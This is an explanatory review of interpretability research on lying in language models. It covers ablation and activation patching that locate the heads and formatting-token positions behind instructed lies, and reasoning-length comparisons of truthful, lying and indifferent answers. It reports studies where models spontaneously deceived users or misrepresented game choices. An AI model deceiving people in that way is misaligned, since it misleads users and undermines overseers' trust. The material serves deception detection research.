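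## Testing whether the added activity produces the false answer

Lenses and probes only read a model's state, so a difference they find between lying and truthful runs may have no effect on the answer. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that the states where deception is easiest to detect are not always the ones that most influence the model's behavior. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct sometimes deceived users in scenarios that gave it an incentive but no instruction to do so. A probe distinguished the deceptive cases from the honest ones with only 53% accuracy at the last token before the response, where guessing would give 50%, but with 93% accuracy in the response itself. Yet directions from the token before the response were better at changing the model's behavior than directions from the response.

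To find out what an answer depends on, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes too.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution:

1. Run the model on the lying prompts and record its answers.
2. Run it again, replacing the output of one component, such as an attention head, with zeros or with its average output over many prompts.
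3. Record how the answers change, and repeat for every component of interest.
4. Do the same with the truthful prompts.

Patching copies a state from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs, which for lying would be:

1. Run the truthful prompt and save the output of each component.
2. Run the lying prompt and record the scores of the true and false answers.
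3. Run the lying prompt again, overwriting one component's output with the saved one, and record the scores again.

They recommend measuring the result with the score difference D, the true answer's score minus the false answer's:

effect = (D_patched − D_lying) / (D_truthful − D_lying)

Suppose D is 5 in the truthful run, where "Canberra" scores higher than "Wellington", and −3 in the lying run. If patching one head raises D in the lying run to 1, the effect is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5. The head accounts for half the difference between the runs, which is enough here to make the model answer "Canberra" again.

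Researchers can also patch activations from the lying run into the truthful one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. A lie may need both the instruction and the subject of the question, so disrupting either could stop it, but neither alone would be enough to produce it.

| Intervention | Result | What it would show |
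| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate a component in both runs | Only the lie disappears | The lie needs the component and the true answer does not |
| Ablate a component in both runs | Both answers break down | The component is part of ordinary answering |
| Copy a truthful state into the lying run | The true answer returns | The lie depends on what differs between the runs at that point |
| Copy a lying state into the truthful run | The model gives a false answer | The copied state is enough to produce a false answer |

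A lack of effect is harder to interpret because other components can take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of what the researchers had removed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports a similar problem for sycophancy. In models with 70 billion parameters, patching a shared set of heads was enough to restore the original behavior, but replacing the heads' outputs with averages did not reliably disrupt it.

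### Lies at the formatting tokens

Huan and colleagues used ablation to follow up a pattern they had seen with the logit lens. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer with a one-word lie, then asked it for the capital of Australia. A chat model's software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's question: a marker that ends the user's turn, then a header with the word "assistant". These tokens are the same for every question, so they are easy to predict.

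The lens showed possible answers at several positions before the reply began:

| Position in the lying run | Logit lens in the late layers | Prediction at the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question mark | "Canberra" | End-of-turn marker |
| Marker that opens the header | "New York", "Sydney" or "Perth" | "assistant" |
| Last position before the reply | "Melbourne" | "Melbourne" |

The entropy was about 2 at the question mark and about 6 at the header marker, as we might expect when many false cities are acceptable. Huan and colleagues call this early appearance of answers "rehearsal". Rehearsal isn't specific to lying, because "Canberra" also appeared repeatedly in the truthful run. In the lying run, the false cities first appeared at the formatting tokens, although the instruction to lie came before the question.

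Huan and colleagues then tested whether the lies depended on these positions. They set the outputs of selected components to zero on 200 examples, usually in five neighboring layers at a time. Another language model scored the answers, giving about 9 to a convincing lie, 6 to a weak one, 3 to gibberish and 0 to the truth.

| What they removed | Layers where lying suffered most |
| --- | --- |
| MLP outputs at the formatting tokens | 1 to 15, especially around 2 |
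| Attention from the formatting tokens to the subject, such as "Australia" | Around 10 |
| Attention from the formatting tokens to words such as "lie" | 11 to 12 |
| Attention output at the last position | Around 13 |

These results suggest that the formatting tokens receive information about the subject of the question and the instruction to lie, their MLPs process both, and the result reaches the last position at around layer 13. Huan and colleagues also found a dip at layer 0 for the last position, which they say is not specific to lying. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, mostly in layers 13 to 23.

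The score alone can't show that the model went back to the truth. An average of 4.5 could come from half true answers and half convincing lies, or from half gibberish and half weak lies. For the MLPs, Huan and colleagues checked the answers separately and found that the model did start telling the truth.

In truthful runs, removing the same MLP outputs made little difference, apart from a drop in measured correct answers around layer 2. Huan and colleagues attribute that drop to their automatic check, which failed to recognize a different wording of the right answer. Removing attention outputs at the formatting tokens also had little effect on true answers.

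The false answers seem to depend on what the model computes at the formatting tokens, while the true answers mostly do not. This is the most direct evidence that lying takes extra computation at particular positions.

### Twelve heads out of 1,024

Huan and colleagues next removed single attention heads in layers 13 and 15, using 50 prompts. Only a few of the 64 heads had much effect. They then searched the whole model for the head whose removal reduced lying most, kept it switched off, and repeated the search to find the next one. After they removed 12 heads, the model gave false answers about as rarely as it did without the instruction.

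Removing 20 heads also prevented a longer false answer. When told to make things up about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with those heads removed, it described the founder of Amazon.

Choosing 12 heads this way involves testing more than 12,000 removals, so some of the benefit on the questions used for the search could be luck. Huan and colleagues don't report a comparison with 12 random heads, or how well the model answers truthful prompts with the selected heads removed. But most heads had almost no effect when removed individually, so 12 random heads are unlikely to have worked as well.

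### Five layers of Llama-2-70b

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, had already found a small set of attention heads by patching. They asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false, with a system prompt telling it either to be honest or to lie. To ensure the statements were easy, they kept only those that the smaller 7-billion-parameter version judged correctly with a probability above 0.85.

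They trained a probe on each head's output in honest runs and tested it in lying runs, and vice versa. Many probes transferred well in the early and middle layers, with accuracies up to about 90%. After about layer 23, accuracy fell as low as 10%.

The researchers then copied attention outputs from honest runs into lying ones, five layers at a time, at the last 25 token positions. With layers 19 to 23, accuracy on science statements rose from 2% to 63%. To find the heads responsible, they repeated the patching on 50 statements, each time leaving out a different one of the 320 heads in those layers. Leaving out any one of 46 heads lowered accuracy. Patching only these 46, less than 1% of the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83%, more than patching all 320 did.

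Probing and patching therefore identified the same part of the model. The truth directions reversed just after the layers where patching restored true answers. The reversal alone is weak evidence, because opposite answers are enough to produce it. Patching, however, shows that the patched layers affect the answer. They affect it through later layers, because attention layers before layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the scores of "True" and "False".

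The number of positions they patched also mattered:

| Final positions patched, 46 heads | Accuracy on science statements in lying runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.4% |
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 35.2% |
| 10 | 35.2% |
| 15 | 70.4% |
| 25 | 83.0% |

A lens or probe usually reads only the last position, so it would have missed most of the positions where patching helped. Those positions include an opening that the researchers wrote for the model's reply, such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". As in the newer Llama model, much of what the lie depends on seems to happen before the last position.

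Patching the 46 heads also raised accuracy with other lying prompts and topics, but by varying amounts. With one prompt, accuracy on science statements rose from 2.5% to 98.1%. With another, which asked for answers "in an inaccurate manner", accuracy reached only 44.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Truth as the default

One objection is that a chat model normally gives true answers, so anything that stops the instruction to lie from reaching the answer should restore the true one. If we deleted the word "lie" from the prompt, the model would output "Canberra", but we would not conclude that it had computed "Melbourne" at that word. Similarly, removing a head that carries the instruction to later positions could restore the true answer even if that head does not compute the false one.

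We would expect a small number of heads on this account. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) shows that the combined average output of a few heads can make a model perform a task, such as one it has picked up from examples in the prompt. For most tasks, using more than about ten heads brought little further improvement. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) finds that models rely on partly different heads for written instructions than for examples. The 12 heads that Huan and colleagues found could therefore carry the instruction to lie, much as other heads carry other instructions.

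Even a random change to a model's internal states can turn a false answer into an honest one. Luikham took scenarios in which the model had made something up and subtracted a deception direction from its states. A direction derived from instructed lies made 97% of the answers honest, and one derived from spontaneous lies made 86% honest. Random directions of the same size made 35% honest on average. The sample was small (the percentages fit 29 scenarios), and some answers might have changed simply because the model generated them again. Without the random directions for comparison, a researcher might have credited the deception directions with the whole effect.

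Damaging a model doesn't always make it more honest, though. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found that zeroing a set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B made the model agree with users' false claims far more often. Halawi and colleagues found that removing random heads helped little when a prompt contained false examples.

The best answer to the objection comes from copying states from a lying run into a truthful one. When Campbell and colleagues did this with the outputs of their 46 heads, accuracy on science statements fell from 96.2% to 19.5%. Damage alone should lower accuracy only to about 50%, the level expected by chance. The model gave mostly false answers, so the copied outputs contained something that produced them.

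The copied activity could carry either the instruction to lie or the finished answer, since both runs were about the same statement. An experiment by Yang and colleagues helps separate these possibilities. They averaged each head's output over lying runs and copied the average into honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 20 lying prompts with up to 100 statements each. If the statements are evenly split between true and false, the average can't contain the right lie for each one. Yet copying the averages for a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the effect on the answers and also rotated the truth direction, while doing so for random heads had almost no effect.

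These heads therefore seem to signal later layers to reverse the answer. But the measure Yang and colleagues describe uses the absolute gap between the scores of "True" and "False", so a weakened true answer could look like a partly successful lie. The rotation is better evidence of reversal. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the false answers have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the answers.

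Campbell and colleagues show that a small set of attention heads carries something that is enough to make the model lie, but not where the model works out the false answer. They acknowledge that the reversal could reflect truth, intent or just the answer tokens.

The objection is stronger against the claim by Huan and colleagues to have found circuits dedicated to lying. Blocking attention to the word "lie" cuts the model off from the instruction, and removing the 12 heads may do the same. Blocking attention to "Australia" leaves the instruction in place, but the score also falls when lies become less convincing, as they might if the model no longer had access to the country and named a random city. The experiments still show that the instruction affects the answer partly through the formatting tokens. The lens showed false cities at those tokens, which is consistent with the model preparing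 its lie there, but no experiment tested whether the model used those cities to produce its answer.

### Zeros and unusual states

Zeroing a head's output can also change it by much more than the difference between lying and truthful runs. Suppose the output is a single number, 9.5 in truthful runs and 10.5 in lying runs. Replacing it with zero in a lying run changes it by 10.5, although the runs differ by only 1. Replacing it with the average, 10, changes it by 0.5 and removes only what varies between the runs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends using averages or outputs from other prompts, because zeros can put the model in states that it never normally reaches.

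In such a state, the answer may come from a part of the model that is normally inactive, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a hidden pathway. If the model returned to "Canberra" through a hidden pathway, the experiment would reveal little about how it normally lies.

The MLP results from Huan and colleagues are the most vulnerable because zeroing five layers at four positions removes 20 outputs at once. The biggest effect was around layer 2, where truthful answers also seemed to get worse. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task, and the same could be true of Llama. The effects at layers 10 to 13 are more convincing because they differ by type of connection and fit together as a route. The results from removing single heads are also less vulnerable because the disturbance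 is smaller.

Campbell and colleagues largely avoid the problem by copying outputs from real runs, so a missing average output can't explain their results. However, combining parts of two runs can still create an unusual state. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which patching produced the expected output through a dormant pathway, and notes that researchers disagree about how common this is.

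### No equally demanding truthful task

Neither study compares lying with a truthful run whose instruction is equally demanding. In Huan and colleagues' truthful run, the model only has to answer the question. The formatting tokens might matter just as much if the model had to name the city that is not the capital, or give the answer in French. Huan and colleagues' evidence still supports their claim that false answers need extra positions, but it doesn't support their conclusion that only lying uses the positions this way.

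Campbell and colleagues came close to such a control with one prompt, which asked the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lies. But the model still gave its ordinary answer to between 81% and 91% of the science statements, so the prompt can't show whether the same heads would carry a reversal instruction that doesn't mention lying.

Yang and colleagues found the same rotation in a task about another person's viewpoint, but they tested the heads only on lying. A useful next step would be to copy the average outputs of those heads from the viewpoint task. If the copied outputs also made the model reverse true and false answers, the heads would be carrying a general instruction to change an answer.

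### From a difference to a causal claim

A researcher who has found a difference with a lens or a probe can test it as follows:

1. **Fix the target.** Use one set of questions to choose the layers, positions and components, and run all later tests on new questions. *The Point of No Return* goes further by choosing heads in one type of scenario and showing that patching them reduces deception in others.
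2. **Prepare three runs.** Use a truthful prompt, a lying prompt and an equally complex truthful one, as in the Canberra-or-Wellington comparison, and line up the token positions.
3. **Patch in both directions.** Copy truthful states into the lying run to see what the lie needs, and lying states into the truthful run to see what is enough to produce it. Count true answers, intended lies, other errors and gibberish separately.
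4. **Copy from a different question.** Take a state from a run in which the model falsely says that Osaka is the capital of Japan, and put it into a truthful run about Australia. If the model says "Melbourne", the state carries the instruction to lie. If it says "Osaka", the state carries a finished answer.
5. **Disturb something else by the same amount.** Patch random heads from the same layers with outputs of similar size, or add random directions. Any truth that returns in these tests is the part that general disruption can explain.
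6. **Check that the states are normal.** *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for Gemma 3. Its interventions left states 0.91 to 1.10 times their usual length, about the same range as natural variation between prompts. A neighboring position was disturbed just as much, but the effect on the model's stated confidence was very different, so disturbance alone could not explain it.
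7. **Check the tool on a known case.** When Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the right name from runs with correct answers, the name disappeared in 99 of 116 cases, compared with 3 for a random direction.
8. **Compare the lie with the control.** Apply the same interventions to the equally complex truthful run. If they disrupt its answer just as much, the components serve that kind of instruction in general.
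9. **Measure how much each answer needs.** Keep a small set of components intact, replace all the others with outputs from other prompts, and enlarge the set until the original answer returns. If lies consistently need more components or positions than the control answers do, that is evidence of extra computation due to lying. The search may not find the smallest possible set, so it should be equally thorough for both.

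## Comparing the length of written reasoning

The logit lens and linear probes compare lies and true answers within one forward pass, which takes a fixed amount of computation. Reasoning models allow a more direct comparison because they write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of it takes another forward pass. If a model writes 100 tokens of reasoning before the true answer "Canberra" and 200 before the lie "Melbourne", it has done about twice as much computation on its reasoning for the lie.

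The count is also easy to get. OpenAI, for example, tells customers how many reasoning tokens a model used without showing the reasoning, so researchers can compare lengths even for models whose internal states they can't read.

Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning goes with harder problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment in which de Varda and colleagues gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models. They timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on the problem. The two measures rose together. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report an average correlation of 0.57 within each type of problem for DeepSeek-R1. Longer questions take more time to read, which could inflate such correlations, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models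 in abductive reasoning* (2026) still reports one for GPT-OSS-120B after adjusting for question length.

### Truth, lies and indifference

Morales and colleagues applied the same measure to lying. They gave 210 four-option multiple-choice questions to Gemma-4-e4b from Google, Qwen-3.5-9b and GPT-OSS-120B. Some questions were about applying a rule, some about facts or common opinion, and some about what a person should do. Each question came with one of three similarly worded system prompts, which told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks "without regard for whether it is actually true or false". The model had to think step by step and then answer with a single letter. In the final data, each model answered every question 11 to 20 times per prompt.

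The instructions to lie and to tell the truth worked. The truth-teller was right at least 99.9% of the time, so the models nearly always had the right answer available, and the liar was wrong 96 to 98% of the time. Morales and colleagues dropped the answers that broke the instruction and compared the rest:

| Model | Truthful reasoning compared with lying | Truthful reasoning compared with indifference | Correct answers when indifferent |
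| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 10.3% shorter | 9.4% shorter | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% shorter | 51.8% shorter | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% shorter | 75.3% shorter | 41.2% |

Gemma used 1.1 times as many reasoning tokens for lies as for true answers, GPT-OSS used twice as many, and Qwen used about three times as many.

The Gemma figure understates the difference because it leaves out responses with no reasoning, which made up 28.4% of truthful runs but only 5.8% of lying runs. If we count those responses as zero tokens and assume that ordinary averages differ by the same ratio as the study's geometric means, lies took nearly 1.5 times as many reasoning tokens as truthful responses.

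Gemma's lies took 22.7% more tokens than its true answers on questions about applying a rule, but there was no significant difference on questions about facts and common opinion, which are the closest to asking for a capital city. Gemma was still more likely to reason at all when it lied on those questions. In GPT-OSS, the reasoning for true answers was about half as long as the reasoning for lies on every type of question.

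### The cost of not caring

Indifference to the truth took about as many tokens as lying in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29.4% more in Qwen. Morales and colleagues had expected it to take the fewest tokens of any condition, since a speaker who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out.

The models also responded differently to the role. Gemma was right much less often than the 25% expected from random guessing, so it behaved more like a liar, while GPT-OSS mostly gave the correct answer.

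The GPT-OSS result fits least well with the idea that falsehood itself takes extra computation. The model's indifferent answers were true three times out of four, yet they took about twice as many tokens as its truthful ones. The false answers are unlikely to account for this alone, because if the true ones had been as short as the truth-teller's, the false ones would have needed to be about 20 times as long to produce the average. Morales and colleagues don't report the lengths of the true and false answers separately, but they have published the data, so the comparison should be easy to make.

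Indifference and lying may still use the same number of tokens for different reasons. The prompt for the indifferent model included an instruction not to care about the truth, but the question included an instruction to think carefully. Morales and colleagues acknowledge this contradiction, and at least one GPT-OSS response mentioned it. Some of the tokens in this condition therefore went into reconciling the instructions, which conflicted less in the lying condition.

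### What the extra tokens are for

The reasoning sometimes resembles the usual account of human lying, in which a liar finds the truth and then withholds it. In one response, GPT-OSS wrote that D was correct and that a liar must not give the correct answer, then chose A. But Morales and colleagues describe such examples as anecdotes, and nobody has counted how many of the extra tokens are spent on withholding the truth. This step also can't explain why GPT-OSS wrote so much before giving true answers in the indifferent role.

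Choosing among wrong options would explain more of the pattern. The truth-teller has one acceptable answer, the liar three and the indifferent speaker four. In one lying run, Gemma picked A, wrote that B and D were false too, and switched to D. In others, models ranked the false options or looked for the most convincing one. In Gemma and GPT-OSS, going from three acceptable answers to four added little length. Similarly, students who named false colors slowed down when they first had a choice, but did not reliably slow down further when they got another option. With two-option questions, the liar would have only one acceptable answer. If lies still took twice as many tokens in GPT-OSS, choosing could not be the main cause.

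The roles themselves could also explain the difference in length. A chat model answers truthfully by default, so "play a truth-teller" changes little, while the other two roles need some interpretation. Qwen wrote about whether a liar has to pick a false option or whether the role affects only how it talks. Gemma sometimes checked at the end that its choice was false.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, together with the steps a standard search algorithm takes to solve each one. The number of steps measures a maze's difficulty exactly. On new mazes of the same kind, the length of the model's reasoning roughly followed difficulty, but on some other kinds of maze, the relationship disappeared. When the researchers removed all the walls, which makes the task trivial, the model often wrote far too much and found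 a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases. They conclude that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than how hard it is.

That model is much simpler than GPT-OSS, whose token counts do follow difficulty in some detail. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums of two and three numbers, in two sizes of GPT-OSS. The harder problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. So an unfamiliar role and a harder task could each lengthen the reasoning, and Morales and colleagues changed both at once in their experiment.

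A liar asked which of four cities is the capital of Australia has three acceptable answers. Asking a truth-teller to name one of the four that is not the capital would give it three as well. If the truth-teller's reasoning were then as long as the liar's, neither the role of liar nor the falsehood would be needed to explain the extra tokens.

The remaining explanation is that models have to reason against their honesty training. In some responses, Qwen wrote that the role might be a test of its safety guidelines. A result about a different kind of decision makes this explanation plausible. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a model would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal state against that decision, it reasoned for longer and changed its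 decision in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test.

Lies that nobody asked for would be better evidence, because the model isn't playing a strange role. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), models played simple games in which they chose A or B and sent the other player a message about their choice. The four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, wrote longer reasoning when the message misrepresented the choice. Taylor and Bergen suggest that this reflects a conflict between training for honesty and training for rational play. But several models misrepresented their choices more often in competitive games, which also call for more strategy, so the extra length could come from the game. Longer reasoning may also make a model more likely to think of bluffing.

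### When more reasoning leads to more honesty

These results are hard to relate to those in *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), mainly because the two studies test opposite directions of cause. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues controlled the amount of reasoning and measured honesty, while Morales and colleagues did the reverse.

Yuan and colleagues gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and if you correct the mistake you lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after writing a set number of sentences of reasoning, from 1 to 64. Without reasoning, the models favored honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning generally made an honest answer more likely, and longer reasoning usually increased the effect.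 Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to answer honestly, but the size of its reasoning budget hardly mattered.

The researchers also stopped the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In dilemmas where reasoning had changed the answer, deceptive recommendations first appeared later than honest ones and took longer to become final. The point where an answer becomes final is similar to a settling layer, but measured in sentences. The delay fits the idea that a model has to move away from an honest default to deceive. Part of the delay arose before the model had written any reasoning, since merely asking it to reason often changed its answer.

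Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable, which would explain their results. When they ran the same dilemma again, deceptive answers changed far more often than honest ones. But deceptive answers must change at a higher rate whenever honest answers are more common. Both runs come from the same distribution, so changes in each direction are equally frequent. If a model is honest in 80% of runs, and 7% of pairs go from deceptive to honest, then 7% also go from honest to deceptive. The rate of change is therefore 7/20, or 35%, for deceptive answers and 7/80, or about 9%, for honest ones. Their test with random noise added to the internal state is better evidence, because its two runs are not interchangeable.

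The two studies are compatible if models are honest by default. A model that has to lie may need extra tokens to keep to its role, while a model that is free to choose may return to honesty as it writes. The data from Morales and colleagues could be used to test the second effect. If reasoning makes models more truthful, the 2 to 4% of lying runs that ended in a true answer should have longer reasoning than the successful lies on the same questions.

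Long reasoning is not a reliable sign of lying. In the dilemmas, longer reasoning made honesty more likely, so a detector based on high token counts could flag the honest answers. But reasoning does not increase honesty in every setting. In the competitive game that Taylor and Bergen used, the reasoning versions of two models misrepresented their choices much more often than the ordinary versions. The dilemmas also don't test lying in the strict sense, because a model that recommends accepting the praise has not said anything it believes to be false.

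### What a token count leaves out

The number of tokens measures how much computation a model did, but not how much the answer required. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict the final answer from the internal state partway through the reasoning. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping once the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on these questions with similar accuracy, compared with up to 30% on hard science questions. Likewise, much of a long chain of reasoning before a lie about a well-known fact could come after the model has settled on its answer.

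The number of reasoning tokens also doesn't measure the layer at which each token's prediction settles. A lie could take three times as many tokens without any prediction settling at a later layer than usual. When a model answers immediately, there are no reasoning tokens to count.

### Measuring layers and tokens on the same questions

Researchers could take both measurements on an open model such as GPT-OSS or Qwen. They could first make the model answer each question without reasoning and record the settling layer of its answer in the truthful and lying runs. Then they could let it reason about the same questions and count the tokens. If some facts are harder to lie about than others, the questions with the largest delay in layers should also have the most extra tokens. If the two are unrelated, the extra tokens probably come from something the questions share, such as the role. Differences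 between single runs are noisy, so each question would need many repetitions.

Stopping the reasoning at each sentence, as Yuan and colleagues did, would show which tokens affect the answer. Suppose the model writes 100 tokens when truthful and 200 when lying, but its answer stops changing after 90 tokens in both cases. The extra 100 tokens then came after the model had reached the lie, perhaps in checking the role. If the lie stopped changing only after 190 tokens, the extra reasoning would be part of how the model arrived at it.

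A probe could test the explanation about choosing among wrong options. With four options, the instruction to lie rules out only the correct letter, so researchers could train a probe to predict which of the other three the model will give. If the probe succeeds before the reasoning starts, what the model then writes about the false options probably did not determine its answer. A preference for one letter could also make the prediction easy, so the order of the options should vary.

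Later in the reasoning, the probe could be detecting an answer letter that the model has already written. For example, *Why2Speak* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would act or abstain. The probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a classifier that used only the text, and jumped to 0.976 at the end. Similarly, once the model has written "the correct answer is D", finding D in its internal state with a lens is no evidence that it worked out the truth silently. A text-only baseline would show how much the internal state adds here too.
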